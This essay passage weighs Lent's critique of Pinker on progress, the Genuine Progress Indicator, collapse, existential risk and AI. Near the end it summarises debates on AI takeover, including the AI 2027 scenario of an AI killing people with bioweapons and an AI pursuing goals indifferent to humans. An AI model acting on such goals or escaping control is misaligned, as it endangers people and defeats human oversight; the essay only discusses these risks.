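Pinker writes that racist violence against African Americans plummeted in the twentieth century and has fallen further since. Lent responds that their imprisonment rose over the same period and that one black man in three can expect to go to prison.

Lent's conclusion that the violence has only changed its form doesn't follow. Racist attacks can become rarer while imprisonment becomes more common, and adding them together requires a way to compare the harm of a beating with that of a year of imprisonment. Lent would also have to show that racism explains the rise in imprisonment. Racism surely explains part of it, but so do the crime boom of the 1960s to 1980s and harsher sentencing in general.

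Lent's complaint that Pinker left out prison is fairer. Pinker counted what governments do to their citizens and graphed the death penalty, so he had good reason to include prison too. American prisons affect vastly more people than executions do.

The one-in-three figure is out of date. Statisticians project it by applying one year's imprisonment rates at each age to a boy born that year, so the estimate falls when fewer men go to prison. The sociologists Jason Robey, Michael Massoglia and Michael Light estimated in 2023 that the risk of imprisonment was one in three for black men born in 1981 but less than one in five for those born in 2001. The incarceration rate of black men dropped by 44% between 1999 and 2019. The harm Lent described was real and enormous, but it had been shrinking for most of two decades when he wrote.

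### The Genuine Progress Indicator

Lent's fifth graph, in which the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) peaks in 1978, would do the most damage to Pinker if it held up.

To calculate the GPI, economists start with household consumption and adjust it downward when incomes are more unequal. They add an estimated money value for things GDP leaves out, such as housework and volunteering, then subtract the costs of crime, commuting, pollution, and lost forest and soil. Lent's source is a 2013 paper by Ida Kubiszewski and colleagues, who combined existing estimates for 17 countries, home to a little over half the world's population, and scaled them up to a world figure. Lent writes that genuine progress has been "steadily falling ever since" 1978, but the paper's data run from 1950 to 2003, ending 15 years before his essay.

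The more serious problem is how the GPI handles lasting environmental damage. Suppose consumption starts at 100 and grows by 2 a year, while environmental damage is 3 every year. In year 1 the index is 97. By year 11 consumption is 120. From the same figures, an economist who subtracts only that year's damage gets 117 and concludes that welfare has risen, while one who subtracts all the damage since year 1 gets 120 − 33 = 87 and concludes that it has fallen.

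Adding up past damage is sometimes right. If a drained wetland would have cleaned 3 units' worth of water every year forever, it makes sense to subtract 3 units every year. But if the 3 units already represent all the future harm, subtracting them again each year counts the same loss many times. The economist Eric Neumayer made this criticism in 2000 and argued that such choices could by themselves produce the widening gap between GDP and the GPI. His argument makes me doubt that the 1978 peak is good evidence of when people's lives stopped improving.

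The GPI also omits most of what Pinker measures. It doesn't directly count longer life, literacy or political freedom. Pinker claims in *Enlightenment now* (2018) that GDP per person goes along with longevity, health and nutrition, and less obviously with peace, human rights and tolerance. Lent is wrong that the GPI results "resoundingly refute" this claim about GDP and flourishing, because the GPI leaves these things out.

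Pinker's correlation, though, mostly shows that rich countries are better places to live than poor ones. It is much weaker evidence of what another few thousand dollars would do for a country that is already rich. The United States is richer than nearly all other democracies, yet Pinker himself calls it "a backward country" because it lags behind them in health, safety, education and happiness.

GDP can also go up when someone's life gets worse. Lent tells the story of Raimundo Brago Gomes, who lived by fishing and growing fruit on the Xingu River in Brazil until the Belo Monte dam forced him out. He now lives behind barred windows in a violent city, and after rent and electricity his pension leaves about 50 cents a day to feed four people. GDP includes the money he now spends but leaves out most of what he lost. One family's case doesn't show how common this is, but it does show why nobody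 should use GDP alone. Pinker mostly avoids doing so. His 75 graphs are themselves an alternative to GDP, and because he keeps the measures separate, readers can see which ones got worse without accepting anyone's estimate of a forest's value in money.

### Money or schooling?

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. The curve rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. It is roughly L = a + b × ln(y), where L is life expectancy and y is income per person. Each doubling of income then adds the same number of years, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $20,000 to $40,000.

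Preston also found that the whole curve had moved up over time, so life expectancy at a given national income was higher than it had been decades earlier. This shift was his main finding, though Lent treats it as an anomaly that Preston "explained away" with advances in medicine. Preston attributed only 10% to 25% of the rise in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to income growth. If, as Lent says, politicians concluded from the curve that they should raise GDP and wait for health to follow, they misread it.

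Lent's sixth graph comes from a 2018 paper by Wolfgang Lutz and Endale Kebede. When they replaced income with schooling, the upward shift disappeared. They used multilevel regressions, which separate differences between countries from changes within them, and found that average education accounts for life expectancy much better than GDP does. Their results suggest that schooling drives both income and health. Lent concludes that the correlation between GDP and health is "spurious".

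A correlation is spurious when two things move together only because something else causes both, as ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather. Lutz and Kebede's result is compatible with a spurious correlation between income and health, but also with income improving health through education. A country that gets richer can build more schools, and educated parents then keep more of their children alive. A regression that holds education constant would hide this effect of income. Richer countries also buy sewers, clinics and food, which help people who never went to school.

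Britain raised its school-leaving age in 1947 and again in 1972, which allows a test of whether schooling itself lengthens life. The economists Damon Clark and Heather Royer compared people born just before and just after the cutoffs and found that the extra schooling had little or no effect on mortality. But these were teenagers in a rich country who could already read. Teaching girls to read in places where their mothers couldn't may reduce mortality far more. So I'd keep Lent's policy advice to invest in schools but drop the word "spurious".

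Pinker could accept nearly all of this. Lent reverses the joke that ends Pinker's chapter, about a dean who chooses wisdom over money and regrets it, but Pinker names knowledge as a cause of progress throughout the book. Pinker and Tupy credit longer lives partly to prosperity and partly to "human ingenuity, largely in the form of vaccines and sanitation". If schooling matters more than income, Pinker gave GDP too much credit, but his larger thesis is stronger.

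### Capitalism, communism and Denmark

Lent accuses Pinker of offering a false choice between industrial capitalism and a communism marked by famines and purges. This leaves out people who want to change capitalism without abolishing it, such as Kate Raworth, who developed doughnut economics.

The accusation has some basis. In his email about Hickel, Pinker credited the fall in poverty to "markets and globalization rather than an overthrow of capitalism and global redistribution". Yet two of his success stories, China and South Korea, combined markets with state intervention, so neither shows what markets do when governments leave them alone. China achieved the largest reduction in poverty after it opened up to markets, but its Communist Party kept control of the big banks. South Korea got rich by selling to the world while its government steered credit to favoured industries.

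Pinker's fuller explanation gives markets a smaller role. According to dwkcommentaries' *Steven Pinker's Analysis of Wealth and Inequality*, he attributes the escape from poverty to applied science, institutions that made it easier to exchange goods and ideas, and a new respect for commerce. Lent's denial that capitalism brought about progress is harder to defend, because for-profit companies supplied much of the cheap clothing, food and lighting that he praises.

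Pinker restated his view in the magazine Aporia, in *Is progress always good?* (Carl and Winegard, 2024), where he responded to Carl and Winegard's worry that technology could leave people without challenges or a purpose. There he attributes progress to reason, to institutions such as science, and to a moral commitment to human flourishing, and doesn't mention capitalism. He writes that every technology has costs, so the question is whether its benefits are larger. His example is that the world used to have famines and now has obesity, which is a problem, but a better one to have.

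Carl and Winegard replied that they hadn't denied this progress, but meant that advances can continue until their harms outweigh their benefits. Lent makes the same argument about GDP. Pinker's comparison with famine doesn't fully answer it, because ending hunger can be a huge gain overall even if the latest cheap snack makes people worse off.

In that reply, Pinker uses Denmark as his standard of success and looks forward to the day when all eight billion people have its "longevity, safety, and affluence". Denmark has a market economy, but it also has high taxes, strong unions and a large welfare state, so someone who wanted to show that laissez-faire drives progress would have picked another country.

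### Who changed people's minds?

Lent's last graph, the one he borrowed from Pinker, shows a decline in web searches for bigoted jokes. Surveys had already found less prejudice, but respondents may lie. Strata of the World's *Book* (2018) explains that Pinker turned to searches because people hardly censor what they type into Google. The check is clever but imperfect, since people may have started getting their jokes from social media instead.

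Pinker credits the decline largely to taboos on bigotry that have become second nature to most people. Lent argues that activists created these taboos, usually against the advice of moderates. A British court convicted Thomas Paine of seditious libel after he defended the rights of man. Police arrested the suffragette Emmeline Pankhurst seven times. Critics called Rachel Carson hysterical when she warned about pesticides in 1962, and eight years later 20 million Americans marched on the first Earth Day.

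The graph can't confirm any of this, because it shows a decline but not its cause. Lent has also picked campaigners whose causes most people now support. Others, such as the Bolsheviks, were just as brave and just as unpopular with moderates, but were wrong. So moderates' dislike of a movement is poor evidence about whether it will do good.

Still, I think Lent is right that moral progress has needed people to fight for it, and Pinker's own examples support him. Pinker writes that shaming campaigns helped to reduce slavery, foot-binding and apartheid. But in his 2019 reply to critics, he sides with people who think progress depends on applying knowledge over those who think it depends on a struggle for power. Abolishing slavery took both. Writers had to persuade the public that slavery was wrong, and then people had to defeat the slaveholders, who had a lot of money at stake and in the United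 States went to war to keep it.

Lent's heroes don't belong entirely to one side of that contrast either. Carson was a marine biologist who based her case on studies of what pesticides did to animals and people. Paine was a leading writer of the Enlightenment, and Pinker opens his reply to critics with a quotation from him.

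## Collapse, existential risk and what past progress can predict

Lent thinks the present course leads to the collapse of civilization, but he doesn't say in the 2018 essay how bad a collapse he means. The word could cover any of these:

| Outcome | What happens | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Setback | People get poorer for years or decades, but governments, trade and science survive | The Great Depression |
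| Collapse with recovery | A society quickly loses much of its population, institutions or economic complexity, and later generations rebuild | The end of the western Roman Empire |
| Collapse without recovery | The survivors' descendants never regain what was lost | None on a world scale |
| Extinction | Everybody dies | Only in other species |

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A setback or collapse that people recover from doesn't count, however many people it hurts.

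### How far the overshoot argument reaches

In the earlier example of a stock that renews by 40 units a year, people who had been using more than 100 units suddenly had to live on 40. That would be a terrible loss, but the 40 units would keep coming. If people rationed them, they might suffer only a setback. If they fought over them, their institutions could collapse, though their descendants could rebuild at a lower level of use. So Lent's premises, if true, give reason to expect a setback and make a recoverable collapse plausible.

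The claim that a collapse would be permanent needs a further premise, that something would prevent recovery. Overuse might destroy a resource's ability to renew itself, as when a fish population shrinks so far that it stops breeding. Or survivors might lack what they need to rebuild, since people have already mined much of the coal and ore near the surface. But survivors would also inherit libraries and cities full of refined metal, so it isn't obvious that rebuilding would be harder than building was the first time.

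A disaster would have to reach everybody to cause human extinction. One that killed 99% of people today would leave about 80 million, far more than were alive when farming began. Failed harvests hit some regions much harder than others, so they are unlikely to kill the last few million people.

The philosopher Toby Ord put numbers on these dangers in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source within the next hundred years:

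| Source | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All sources, including others not listed here | 1 in 6 |

On these figures, climate change and other environmental damage together make up a little over 1% of the total. Ord says his numbers are rough judgements that could easily be three times too high or too low. Tripling the environmental ones would still leave them below 4% of the total. He also treats environmental damage as a risk factor, meaning it can make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by starting a war. The numbers in the table don't include that indirect effect.

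Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, thinks the indirect effects deserve far more attention. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), he and his colleagues argued that scientists had neglected warming of 3°C or more. They described how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease could feed one another, so that a failed harvest in one country might lead to a war between several others. They proposed a research programme to find out how bad things could get, but didn't estimate the probability of extinction. If there is as little research as they say, there isn't much evidence for Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 or for a higher one.

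Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) comes closer to supplying what Lent's essay lacks. Kemp surveys thousands of years of states and empires, which he calls Goliaths because they rest on domination, and argues that inequality made them fragile. Collapse often left ordinary people better off, he says, and skeletons suggest that people grew taller after Rome fell. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse because rulers who are losing power now have nuclear weapons, most people can no longer feed themselves without a working economy, and the climate is changing faster than it did for earlier societies. These are reasons to fear a very deep collapse, but nuclear war, the one that comes closest to threatening everyone, isn't a form of overshoot.

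### What a good record can rule out

Pinker's graphs are weak evidence about dangers such as nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a graph of deaths in nuclear war since then would be flat at zero whether the chance of one had been 0.5% or 0.1% a year. The probability of getting through those 81 years without a nuclear war would be about 67% at the higher rate and about 92% at the lower, so the record favours the lower rate by only about 1.4 to 1. Over the next hundred years, however, the chance of a nuclear war would be 39% at the higher rate and just under 10% at the lower.

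People can learn a lot about old dangers from a long record. Humans have lived through at least 2,000 centuries of asteroids and volcanoes. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping them out each century, their chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion. Any species still alive will find that it has always survived, which weakens the argument a little, but other mammal species also tend to last for around a million years. Nobody has a record like that for nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Overshoot is also hard to predict from past progress because living standards can keep rising until the reserves are almost gone.

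The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admires Pinker and agrees with nearly all his facts. But in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, he draws an analogy with an imagined book, published in 1923, about how much life had improved for Europe's Jews since their emancipation. Its author might admit that a freak event could undo everything, then point out how many things would have to go wrong at once, and soberly predict more improvement.

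Aaronson chose his example with hindsight, and an author who predicted in 1923 that child mortality would keep falling would have been right. The analogy doesn't make disaster likely, but it shows that a careful person with accurate graphs can miss the most important event of the century. It also shows that worldwide averages can hide mass murder, since most of Pinker's long-run trends recovered after 1945 despite the killing.

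Pinker says he never offered the graphs as a guarantee. In his 2019 reply to critics, he writes that the future "depends entirely on what we do now." He calls himself conditionally optimistic about climate change because he thinks people can solve the problem if they keep up the efforts that solved earlier ones. He hasn't lost faith in those efforts. In *How the world left Steven Pinker behind*, McRedmond (2025) reports that he stressed that the world isn't sliding back into the dark ages.

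This is a good defence against the charge that Pinker merely extrapolates from past trends. It also means that his graphs record problems people solved, mostly after seeing the harm. Chemists, for example, noticed the damage to the ozone layer while there was still time to ban the chemicals causing it. People would have to prevent a sudden, irreversible disaster without having seen one first, and the history of progress includes far fewer examples of that.

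### Does fear make people give up?

In the "Existential Threats" chapter of *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that warnings of doom can themselves be dangerous. He asks why people would give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons if humanity is finished anyway. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook is bad enough that people should focus on themselves and their loved ones.

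The survey is weaker support than it seems, because agreeing with a gloomy statement is different from doing nothing, and gloomy people may expect doom more readily. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran the survey, also found that more than three-quarters of respondents thought people need to transform their worldview and way of life, which is close to Lent's own view.

Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, went through part of the chapter almost line by line in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (2018). On fatalism, Torres answers that people who study these risks want to prevent them, and quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a founder of the field, on the aim of taking "a sober look at what could go wrong". Torres also has a worry close to Pinker's own, that pessimism can lead people to accept destruction as inevitable.

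Lent shares this worry, and a year after criticizing Pinker he made much the same case against someone more pessimistic than himself. In *Deep Adaptation* (2018), the sustainability professor Jem Bendell told readers to prepare for a collapse that he said climate change had made inevitable. Lent replied in *What Will You Say to Your Grandchildren?* (2019), an essay on the website Resilience, that this belief could become self-fulfilling by drawing effort away from changing society.

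Bendell replied, also on Resilience, that Lent had no evidence for this. He said his students had become more radical after accepting that collapse was coming, and other people had quit their jobs to become activists. But people who seek out a course or a movement about collapse aren't typical, so his examples don't show how the message affects everyone else. Pinker, Lent and Bendell all lack good evidence about the average effect of frightening people.

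The exchange also made Lent clearer about how likely he thought collapse was. In a second article, he called it "a real near-term possibility, perhaps even likely, but not certain." He argued that climate and society are both complex systems in which small causes can have large effects, so no model can forecast their combined path. Bendell had compared civilization to a patient with terminal cancer. Lent objected that doctors know the odds for cancer from thousands of earlier patients, whereas there has been only one global civilization. This is a good argument against any certainty about the future. It counts against Bendell's claim that collapse is inevitable, any inference from Pinker's graphs that the future is safe, and Lent's own confidence in 2018 that the present course led to collapse.

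Lent also added an outcome missing from his first essay. He fears that growing inequality could split humanity in two, which he calls TechnoSplit and considers perhaps more disturbing than a full collapse. A permanent split might count as an existential catastrophe even though civilization would, in a sense, survive. He never mentions Pinker in the exchange.

### The "Existential Threats" chapter

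Torres mainly criticizes the chapter's scholarship, arguing that it takes at least two quotations completely out of context, relies on popular articles for scholarly claims, and attacks positions that serious researchers don't hold. Torres admired Pinker's earlier work before reading the book, but also had years of work on existential risk to defend.

Pinker lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell among experts who are sceptical that AI threatens humanity, although Russell is one of the best-known people warning that it might. Monbiot found a similar problem with the extinction rates, so Torres wasn't the only critic to find a source that didn't support Pinker's point. When Torres repeated the charges in Salon, Coyne replied on Why Evolution Is True that the supposed errors were mostly disputes over whether quotations matched their authors' views. The errors matter more than Coyne suggests,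 because readers who can't judge the arguments will rely on the list of experts, though a misused quotation doesn't make Pinker's argument wrong.

Pinker's arguments about AI need a separate answer. In Aaronson's summary, Pinker thinks intelligence is a bundle of special-purpose skills, which makes the idea of a general artificial intelligence "barely coherent". He thinks people imagine machines wanting to conquer because evolution made humans that way. He adds that a machine with a brilliant plan would still need factories, materials and human cooperation. He finds it absurd that a superintelligence would misread an instruction and turn the universe into paperclips, since understanding what people mean is part of being intelligent.

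Aaronson replies that if skills and motives are separate, as Pinker says, then a highly skilled AI could pursue a goal that looks insane to people. It could understand an instruction without caring about it, just as a good con artist knows exactly what the victim wants. On physical limits, Aaronson imagines a mammoth looking over the first humans and correctly noting that it is bigger and stronger, which would have remained true for a long time. He still didn't conclude that AI was the most urgent danger, and in 2018 he expected more ordinary disasters to come first.

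### Pinker on AI since 2019

In his 2019 reply to critics, Pinker called artificial general intelligence that displaces humans "a sci-fi fantasy". He described the neural networks of the day as shallow, observed that a translation program couldn't paraphrase a sentence or answer questions about it, and cited Gary Marcus, Judea Pearl and Geoffrey Hinton as experts who thought such networks had hit a wall. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) pointed out that an OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow.

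Alexander wrote the letter after challenging Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. In it he reviews several of Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop failing at simple tasks, such as adding one trophy to two. In 2023, when chatbots still struggled to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, he said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander argues that each generation has been better than the last and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below human ability.

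The two sides have swapped roles here, with Alexander extrapolating from a rising trend and Pinker insisting that a trend can stop. Pinker has been bad at forecasting what AI can do. That should lower confidence in his claim that the idea of general intelligence barely makes sense, but it doesn't settle whether a very capable AI would want to harm people or could kill everyone.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate, calling such contests a spectator sport. He stood by his claim that most "doomer scenarios are preposterous", but granted in the subtitle that the dangers of AI are real. His much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published in November, opens with the darker ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander puts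 the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and that 2027 was only weeks away. The remark about the date is a little unfair, since the killing in that scenario happens in mid-2030.

Four days later Pinker appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast, in an episode titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), which raised the question of where such precise-sounding odds come from. That is a fair question about both Alexander's numbers and Ord's. Lent's point about cancer applies to both, because there are no earlier cases to count. But without good odds, nobody can say the risk is small either.

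Between those two articles, Pinker signed a statement that may look like a change of mind. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released it on 18 November under the heading *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could "concentrate power and escape human control". Pinker is the first signatory listed, and Torres also signed.

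The statement doesn't mention extinction. A person can object to a company's conduct and advertising without thinking that its products will kill everyone. The signatories range from founders of AI companies to people campaigning to halt AI development. Pinker's mocking article about AI doom came out five days later.

### Lent on AI and the corporation

Five years after his essay on Pinker, Lent treated AI as an existential risk in *To Counter AI Risk, We Must Develop an Integrated Intelligence* (2023), also published on Resilience. Here he does discuss extinction, but as a danger from AI rather than an extension of his overshoot argument. He fears that a superhuman AI might harm people as a side effect of pursuing its own goal, much as people are driving orangutans towards extinction without hating them.

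Lent then argues that AI researchers mistake intelligence for the analytical kind that IQ tests measure and overlook the "animate intelligence" that people share with other living things, which includes feelings and bodily sensations. Like Pinker, he denies that intelligence is a single quantity, but he draws the opposite conclusion about the danger of AI. His distinction does little to support that conclusion, because a machine without feelings could be dangerous or harmless depending on its goals and who controls it. His more useful point is that nobody can align a machine with human flourishing without some idea of what people need to flourish.

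Lent also connects AI to his older complaint about growth. He calls the limited liability corporation "an embryonic form of misaligned AI", because it pursues shareholder returns whatever the harm to people or nature. On this view, AI would speed up damage that corporations already do. His book *Ecocivilization* (2026) develops the comparison. *An Excerpt from Ecocivilization* describes the corporation as a "superhuman algorithm" that has escaped its constraints.

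The comparison shows well how an organization can do harm that none of its members wants, but it misleads if readers take it literally. Corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or leak documents, and governments regularly tax, fine and break up corporations. Lent also gets his main legal example wrong. He says the Supreme Court made shareholder returns paramount in 1919, in a case over Henry Ford's decision to raise wages. Michigan's supreme court decided the case, and the shareholders were suing over dividends. American directors have much more freedom than he suggests.

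### One crisis or a list of risks

Ord ranks dangers separately so that people can see where effort would do the most good. Lent thinks this overlooks the dangers' common cause. In his view, inequality, climate breakdown, ecological damage and runaway technology all come from an economy that has to grow, so fixing one leaves the others in place.

This point has some merit, because a list of separate risks can hide how likely they are to strike together. Suppose there are five possible disasters, each with a 10% chance of happening this century, and civilization can survive any one of them but not two. If they are independent, the chance of two or more is about 8%. Now suppose they share a cause that has a 20% chance of being active. If it is active, each disaster independently has a 50% chance of happening, and otherwise none can happen. Each disaster still has a 10% chance overall, so the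 list of risks is the same, but the chance of two or more doubles to about 16%.

Growth may not be the shared cause of these risks. It doesn't cause asteroid strikes, and the Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear weapons without shareholder-owned corporations. Soviet planners also drained most of the Aral Sea to grow cotton, but they too were pursuing higher output, so that case fits Lent's criticism of growth better than his criticism of corporations. Even if the risks do share a cause, it may not be the best target. If replacing the world economy would take a century and securing dangerous laboratories would take five years, it makes sense to start with the laboratories.

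Bendell's harshest objection was that Lent's alternative, an "ecological civilization" with a steady economy and more power for ordinary people, is a "fairytale". Lent answered that critics had dismissed Thomas Paine's ideas about human rights in the same way, and that groups such as the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain are already trying out parts of the new society. But Paine's ideas took about 150 years to reach the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Lent admits that there isn't that much time.

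*Ecocivilization* gives a more practical answer, which is to make every large corporation renew its charter every five years by showing that it had served people and the planet as well as made a profit. Panels of employees, customers and neighbours, perhaps chosen by lot, would decide. A company that kept failing could have to give some of its shares to the people it had harmed. Lent concedes that voluntary versions have had almost no effect on the world economy. More than five thousand companies have been certified since 2006, but no major listed ones. A legislature could at least vote on a compulsory version. But companies would then have a strong reason to move to countries that didn't adopt it, so many governments would have to act together. Neither the AI essay nor this extract returns to Pinker.

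Lent's insistence on such a large change creates a difficulty for his argument. In 2019 he wrote that a worldwide carbon price and public investment in renewable energy would still fall "woefully short", and he said of the transformation he wanted, "it seems unlikely to me, too". If he is right about both, the measures he calls inadequate are also the ones most likely to happen. They would still be worth having by his own account, which holds that there will be "a huge difference" between 2.5° and 3° of warming.
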